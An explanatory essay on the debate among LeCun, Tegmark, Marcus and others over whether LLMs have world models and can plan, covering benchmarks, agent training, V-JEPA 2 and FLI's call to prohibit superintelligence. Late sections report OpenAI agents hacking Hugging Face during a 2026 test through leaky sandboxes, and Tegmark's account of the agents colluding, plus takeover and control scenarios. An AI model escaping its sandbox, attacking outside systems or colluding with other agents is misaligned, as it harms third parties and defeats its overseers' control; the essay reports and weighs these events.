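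The quarrel over regulation concerned the European Union's AI Act, which negotiators hoped to finish in early December. The European Parliament wanted the law to cover foundation models, the large general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, on which companies build products. Meyer (2023) reported in *Europe’s quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt* that Germany, France and Italy wanted the makers of these models to regulate themselves, with stricter rules for high-risk applications. Tegmark wrote that exempting such models "would make the EU AI Act the laughing-stock of the world", and blamed big tech. LeCun answered that the real conflict was between open-source and closed AI, with Meta and the French start-up Mistral on the open side. Ng thought France and Germany had good reason to object.

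The dispute then became personal. On 26 November Tegmark told Cédric O, a former French digital minister who had co-founded Mistral and was leading its lobbying, that "former officeholders should not engage in political activities related to their former portfolio". LeCun called Tegmark's accusations "ignominious", and in another reply to him described AI doomers as "the 'useful idiots' of the proprietary AI industry". A few weeks earlier, according to Business Insider, LeCun had similarly told Hinton that Hinton and Bengio were "inadvertently helping" companies that wanted to ban open research. Hinton told Ng that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the threat.

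LeCun was wrong about at least one fact. He said the rules on foundation models were "added late in the text", but Marcus, in *Meta's Chief AI Officer is lying about the EU AI Act*, traced them to May 2022, before ChatGPT existed. In December 2023, negotiators agreed to keep some duties for makers of general-purpose models, with lighter duties for makers of open-source models.

Marcus agreed with LeCun about LLMs' understanding and with Tegmark about regulation. These views are consistent, because an LLM without a world model could still help someone do harm. Someone who thinks LLMs understand a great deal might likewise prefer to regulate products.

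### LeCun's definition

In 2024 LeCun set out on X what he meant by a world model:

*h*(*t*) = Enc(*x*(*t*))

*s*(*t*+1) = Pred(*h*(*t*), *s*(*t*), *a*(*t*), *z*(*t*))

Here *x*(*t*) is what the system observes at time *t*, such as a camera image, and an encoder, Enc, turns it into a more useful description, *h*(*t*). The system's estimate of the current state of the world is *s*(*t*), and *a*(*t*) is an action it might take. Everything unknown that will affect the result, such as whether the driver ahead is about to brake, is represented by *z*(*t*). The predictor, Pred, computes the next state from *h*(*t*), *s*(*t*), *a*(*t*) and *z*(*t*), and trying different values of *z*(*t*) gives the range of possible next states. *Critiques of World Models* (2025) likewise defines a world model as a system that predicts the next state from the current state and an action, and extends the idea to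 minds and societies.

The map in Llama-2 does not represent actions. Suppose a probe correctly reads off the coordinates of Dover and Calais. These give the distance and direction between the two towns, but they are the same whether a driver leaving Dover for Calais takes the ferry or drives into the sea. To predict that the car arrives in the first case and sinks in the second, a system also has to represent what driving does and what water does to cars. Llama-2 may well answer correctly when asked what would happen, but not because of the coordinates.

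In the same post, LeCun described LLMs as a simplified special case of a world model, in which the state is a window of recent text and there is no action. But text can also record actions. A log from a program like AutoGPT contains commands followed by their results, and a model that predicts the result that follows a command is predicting what the command will do.

The definition also weakens LeCun's argument about multiplying errors. In April 2026 he was still presenting a planner whose world model works "auto-regressively in representation space", meaning that each predicted state becomes the input for the next prediction. Errors can accumulate there too, though his planner repeatedly takes new observations of the world.

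### Taxi routes, rhymes and puzzles

Some of the best evidence for a world model in LeCun's sense comes from the board game Othello. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network to predict legal moves from lists of moves, without giving it the rules or a board. Probes could read the position of the pieces from the network's activity. When the researchers altered that internal position, the network predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. Each move is an action, so the network had learned how actions change its world, although that world has only 64 squares and fixed rules.

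For *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in New York. Nearly every turn the networks proposed was legal. The researchers then checked whether the networks treated two routes to the same junction as leading to the same place, as a coherent map requires. Often they did not, and the street map implied by their predictions contained impossible roads. Forcing a network off its chosen route at 1% of turns cut its success rate from nearly 100% to about two-thirds. So it could give good directions without a coherent map, which supports Marcus and LeCun. Networks trained on random wandering instead of efficient routes formed better maps, presumably because their training data included what happens after a wrong turn.

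Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published evidence of planning by a language model in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). Its researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a line of verse ending in "grab it" and examined its internal activity before it began the next line. Patterns for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active, and Claude then wrote a line ending in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" pattern, it wrote a different line ending in "habit". LeCun had called LLMs reactive, but here the model selected the final word first and then chose earlier words that led to it. The result supports the view that Claude has a model of how text unfolds, in which the only action is to add a word. It does not show that Claude can simulate anything outside the text.

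The same study bears on Davis's question about use. Claude activated a pattern for Texas when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced that pattern with the one for California, the answer became "Sacramento". Claude was therefore using geographical knowledge to reach a further conclusion, but that knowledge was of which state a city belongs to, the kind of marker that Gurnee and Tegmark had tried to rule out as an explanation of their map.

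A second study by Vafa and colleagues, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), was less encouraging for Tegmark. It tested a network that predicted the orbits of planets accurately but had not learned what causes them. When the researchers adapted the network to predict the forces on those planets, its answers did not follow Newton's law of gravity. Like the network trained on taxi routes, this one was trained from scratch on one kind of data, so the result may not carry over to an LLM that has also been trained on physics textbooks.

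Planning puzzles test what LLMs can do without examining their internal workings. In Blocksworld, a system has to find a sequence of moves that rearranges stacks of blocks. Mystery Blocksworld is the same puzzle with the names of the objects and actions disguised, so that a model cannot just recall a familiar plan. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati reported in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) that earlier LLMs had solved hardly any of the disguised puzzles. OpenAI's o1-preview, trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering, solved 97.8% of the ordinary puzzles and 52.8% of the disguised ones. It solved only about 24% of the ordinary puzzles that needed at least 20 moves.

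A year later, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp compared newer models with LAMA, a conventional planning program, in *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*. OpenAI's GPT-5 solved about as many standard problems as LAMA did. Disguising the problems still made every LLM perform worse, but the drop was smaller than it had been for earlier models.

In October 2023 LeCun wrote that making LLMs bigger and training them on more data would not fix their poor planning. He also said that a real solution would have to stop producing one token at a time. The labs later scaled up their models and also trained them to reason at length before answering, but these models still produce one token at a time.

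## Working agents and calls to prohibit superintelligence, 2025 and 2026

In March 2025, as the labs were turning reasoning models into agents, the Future of Life Institute published *Keep the Future Human*, an essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the institute. Aguirre (2025) argued that AI becomes dangerous when it combines three properties: autonomy (acting without much supervision), generality (doing many kinds of task) and intelligence (doing them well). A chess program is intelligent but not general. The chatbots of 2023 were general but had little autonomy, because a person had to act on what they wrote.

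Aguirre then listed abilities in which AI still fell short of human experts and guessed how each would reach human level. Four of these abilities relate to LeCun's objection.

| Ability | By scaling up present methods | By adding known techniques | Only with new research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 10% | 85% | 5% |
| World models | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| Agency (acting on plans to reach goals) | 5% | 90% | 5% |
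| Embodied intelligence (acting in the physical world) | 5% | 85% | 10% |

Aguirre doesn't name LeCun in this chapter of the essay, but he partly agrees with him. According to Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, LeCun told an interviewer in May 2025 that "just scaling up LLMs" would never produce human-level AI. Aguirre gave scaling alone at most a one-in-five chance of achieving any of these four abilities. They disagree about whether existing techniques can fill the gaps. Aguirre expected that the labs could fill them this way, and noted that wrappers can make an LLM into an agent.

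Aguirre concluded that AI was "quite on-track" for broadly above-human intelligence, which is more confident than his estimates justify. If world models have a 30% chance of needing new research, the chance that all four abilities arrive without new research is at most 70%. It would be about 57% if the four were independent, but Aguirre expected them to improve together, so his implied figure is between the two. These odds are also his own guesses. His better argument was that companies were spending several times the cost of the Apollo programme on the problem, so "we should not bet on failure".

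### How the labs trained agents

AutoGPT used GPT-4 for work nobody had trained it to do. The labs later used reinforcement learning to train models directly for such work. Engineers give the model a problem whose answer a program can check, such as doing a sum or fixing faulty code. The model makes many attempts, writing out its reasoning each time. The training algorithm then adjusts the network to make the tokens in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely.

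For an agent, each attempt also includes commands and their results. Suppose the task is to repair a bug. The model opens a file, changes a line and runs the tests, which fail. It reads the error message, changes a different line and runs the tests again, and they pass. Training then reinforces the whole sequence, including the recovery from the first bad guess. LeCun's argument about multiplying errors depends on how often a model makes mistakes it never repairs, and this training lowers that rate.

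Aguirre used the same arithmetic to explain why the agents of early 2025 were still poor at long tasks. He credited progress since GPT-4 to tools, better scaffolds and retraining models to use both. On a test of graduate-level science questions, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 56% and its reasoning models o1 and o3 scored 78% and 88%, compared with an average of 70% for human experts.

Scaffolds also went beyond AutoGPT's single loop. Aguirre describes a scaffold in which one copy of a model proposes several solutions to a mathematics problem, a second checks each solution, and a third combines the results. The division of labour resembles LeCun's 2022 design, in which an actor proposes plans and a cost module scores them. But every part of the scaffold is an LLM working in text, and none has to predict the next state of the world.

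LeCun did not think any of this was enough. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025) summarises a July 2025 conversation in which he said that LLMs lack persistent memory, reasoning, planning and an understanding of the physical world. He also objected that they use a fixed amount of computation on every response. The amount is fixed for each token, but a reasoning model can write a hundred tokens for an easy problem and 50,000 for a hard one, so the total for a response is no longer fixed.

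### Longer tasks

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, produced the best-known measure of AI agents' progress. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025), METR timed skilled people on mostly software tasks and gave the same tasks to AI agents. It then estimated the length of task, measured by how long people take, at which each agent succeeds half the time. That length was about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then among the best models, and for leading models it had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

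At that rate, the best models would have reached a little under three hours by February 2026. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 that month was about 14.5 hours. The range was wide, from 6 to 98 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model, but even 6 hours is well ahead of the trend. On this measure, Tegmark's claim that gaps close faster than expected has held up well. However, succeeding half the time is a low standard. When METR required success four times in five, the figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell to about 15 minutes. A program can also score most of these tasks, and such tasks are the easiest to train on.

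The same is true of much of mathematics. According to Aguirre, o3 had already scored 25% on a set of problems written to challenge elite mathematicians.

When a program checks an agent's answers, a wrong attempt does little harm because the program rejects it and the agent can try again. An agent that runs a company or a power station has no such checker, and some of its mistakes would be permanent.

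### LeCun's company and the physical world

LeCun left Meta in November 2025 to found Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Meta's decision to work only on LLMs had contributed to his departure. He called the AI industry "completely LLM-pilled" and said that current systems cannot build a world model that connects cause and effect. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) put the company's first funding round at a reported $1 billion. According to *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (Constantin, 2026), AMI is building world models for industry.

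In a conversation published by the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, LeCun explained how such a model could be useful. Once a system can predict the properties of a chemical compound, for example, it can search backwards for the changes that would produce a desired property. He expected the same method to work for treating patients and controlling factories and robots.

By then LeCun had a working system as well as a design. In June 2025 he and colleagues at Meta published *V-JEPA 2*, which describes a model trained on over a million hours of internet video. They used less than 62 hours of robot recordings to train a second part, which predicts the results of a robot arm's movements. To have the arm move a cup, a person gives the system a picture of the cup in its new place. The system tests sequences of movements in its world model, picks the one whose predicted result is closest to the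 picture, makes the first movement and plans again. Robot arms in two laboratories picked up and moved objects this way, although the system had no training data from either laboratory.

This is planning in LeCun's strict sense. He admitted in 2023 that nobody knew whether his machine would work, and this result is a partial answer. A machine that can clear a table is still a long way off, and the experiment did not test the safety constraints that he says would keep such machines under control.

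At the RAISE Summit in Paris in July 2026, LeCun argued that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online. In a 2024 post, he had calculated that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and, with optic nerves carrying roughly 20 megabytes a second, has taken in about 10^15 bytes. A large LLM of the time trained on about 2 × 10^13 bytes of text, about one-fiftieth as much. But bytes are a poor measure of how much a learner gets from data. Most of what a child sees barely changes from one second to the next, and children born blind also come to understand the physical world. The comparison is a reason to train machines on video, which companies that build LLMs can also do.

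Aguirre thought the physical gap would probably close without new research. He noted that reinforcement learning already works well on robots, in simulation and in the real world, and that engineers can combine it with models that handle text and images. He wrote that self-driving systems were improving rapidly, though processing video in real time was still difficult.

LeCun still uses cars as his counterexample. After Elon Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived, LeCun replied in November 2026 that there were still no fully self-driving cars, according to the Telugu news outlet Andhrajyothy (2026). That is a fair answer to Musk, but it is less useful against FLI, which worries about what AI could do over a computer network.

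### Agents outside their sandboxes

During a test run in July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Agents in 2023 had mostly failed at far simpler tasks, so the hack is good evidence that LLM agents have become much better at pursuing goals, even against another company's defences.

A successful hack is not evidence that the agents had goals beyond their task or would have resisted being switched off. To cause human extinction, agents would also need far greater abilities than it takes to hack one company, and everyone who might intervene would have to fail.

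In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, Forlini (2026) asked LeCun about the summer's incidents. LeCun said he had "zero concerns" about them and was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. He said the incidents were "totally preventable" because "the sandboxes were leaky and horribly designed", and that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do".

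LeCun may well be right about the sandboxes. But in 2022 he had written that giving an LLM a goal on the fly was essentially impossible, and now he was defending LLM agents by saying that they pursue the goals people give them. His explanation also fits Tegmark's heat-seeking missile, which does what its owner built it to do. And the plan for safe AI that LeCun described in Toronto starts with a machine in a sandbox. If some of the world's best-funded labs build leaky sandboxes, he needs to explain who will build better ones and who will check them.

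FLI drew the opposite lesson from the same events. On 24 September 2026, after a week of discussions about AI among world leaders at the United Nations, Aguirre (2026) said in *Statement* that AI companies had "already lost control of their products". He asked every country to license AI systems both before development and before release, and to make companies liable for harm and their executives criminally liable. He also asked countries to shut unsafe companies out of their markets and halt work on the most dangerous capabilities, especially AI that improves itself. LeCun had argued in 2023 that governments should regulate products and leave research alone. Rules that apply only to released products might not have covered the Hugging Face hack, which happened during a test.

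Tegmark also discussed the hack in an interview with the science communicator Brian Keating. According to InternetUA's *Надрозумний ШІ може стати новим видом, який витіснить людей* (2026), he pointed out that the agents had found one another, cooperated, suspected each other of cheating and quarrelled. He compared superintelligent AI to a new species because it could copy itself and its robots could build more robots. He said that people keep horses because they like them or find them useful, but kill ants that get in the way, and that if robots wanted to cover California with data centres, people who tried to save their homes would become an obstacle.

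In InternetUA's account, which does not mention LeCun, Tegmark complained that people who say humans will always be in charge never explain how they would control billions of machines that are smarter and faster than they are. LeCun is one of those people. According to The Decoder, he thinks humans would stay at the top of the food chain even if AI became far more capable. He does have an explanation, which relies on the built-in objectives and constraints of his own design, but nobody has tested it on a machine anywhere near that capable. He also replies that being intelligent doesn't make something want to dominate, but this doesn't address Tegmark's example, in which the robots in California want the land and have no wish to rule anyone.

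### From a pause to a prohibition

FLI's main demand had changed by then. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported that FLI launched a one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October 2025. The signatories, including Hinton and Bengio, call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only with strong public support and a "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably".

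The 2023 letter was a call for a six-month pause, while the new statement has no time limit and does not mention any particular kind of model. FLI's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. A machine could meet this definition and still drive badly. The prohibition would also apply to a superintelligence built from LeCun's world models, so the case for it does not depend on whether LLMs can plan. If LeCun is right that LLMs are a dead end, the companies that build them lose little by agreeing to the prohibition.

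It is less clear what the prohibition would stop today. No lab can predict which training run will produce a superintelligence, and the statement does not specify who would decide. Its supporters also described it differently. Tegmark, then FLI's president, said that experts "want to ban" superintelligence, while Stuart Russell said the proposal was not a ban in the usual sense, only a requirement for adequate safety measures. In September 2026 Aguirre, by then FLI's president and chief executive, demanded licences and a halt to self-improving AI, which would be easier to turn into law.

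Tegmark also overstated the public's support. He said that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". FLI's poll had found that 5% supported the current unregulated development, but a person can want regulation and still want the United States to develop superintelligence first. More directly, the poll found that a clear majority, 64%, thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable.

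### Whether the agents refute LeCun

LeCun can reply that none of these agents is the kind of system he criticised. He said that LLMs cannot plan, and that making them bigger would not help. The labs made them bigger, but also trained them by trial and error, gave them tools and let them check one another's work. He was largely right that predicting text was not enough by itself, and Aguirre's table supports this.

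But contrary to LeCun's prediction, the labs did not have to give up the LLM. The agents still produce one token at a time, and they have no separate module that predicts the state of the world. They partly make up for this by acting and looking at the result, which works well when a mistake can be undone. A coding agent, for example, can run its code and check whether it works. V-JEPA 2 is more like the planner LeCun had in mind, but so far it has planned only simple tasks, such as moving cups.

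The narrower claim also gives LeCun a weaker argument about safety. He had argued that fear of the AI companies were building was premature, but the owner of a hacked server is harmed whether the attacker was an LLM or an LLM with training, tools and a scaffold. His answer about the leaky sandboxes seems to accept this, since it depends only on people being able to contain the agents, whether or not the agents can plan.
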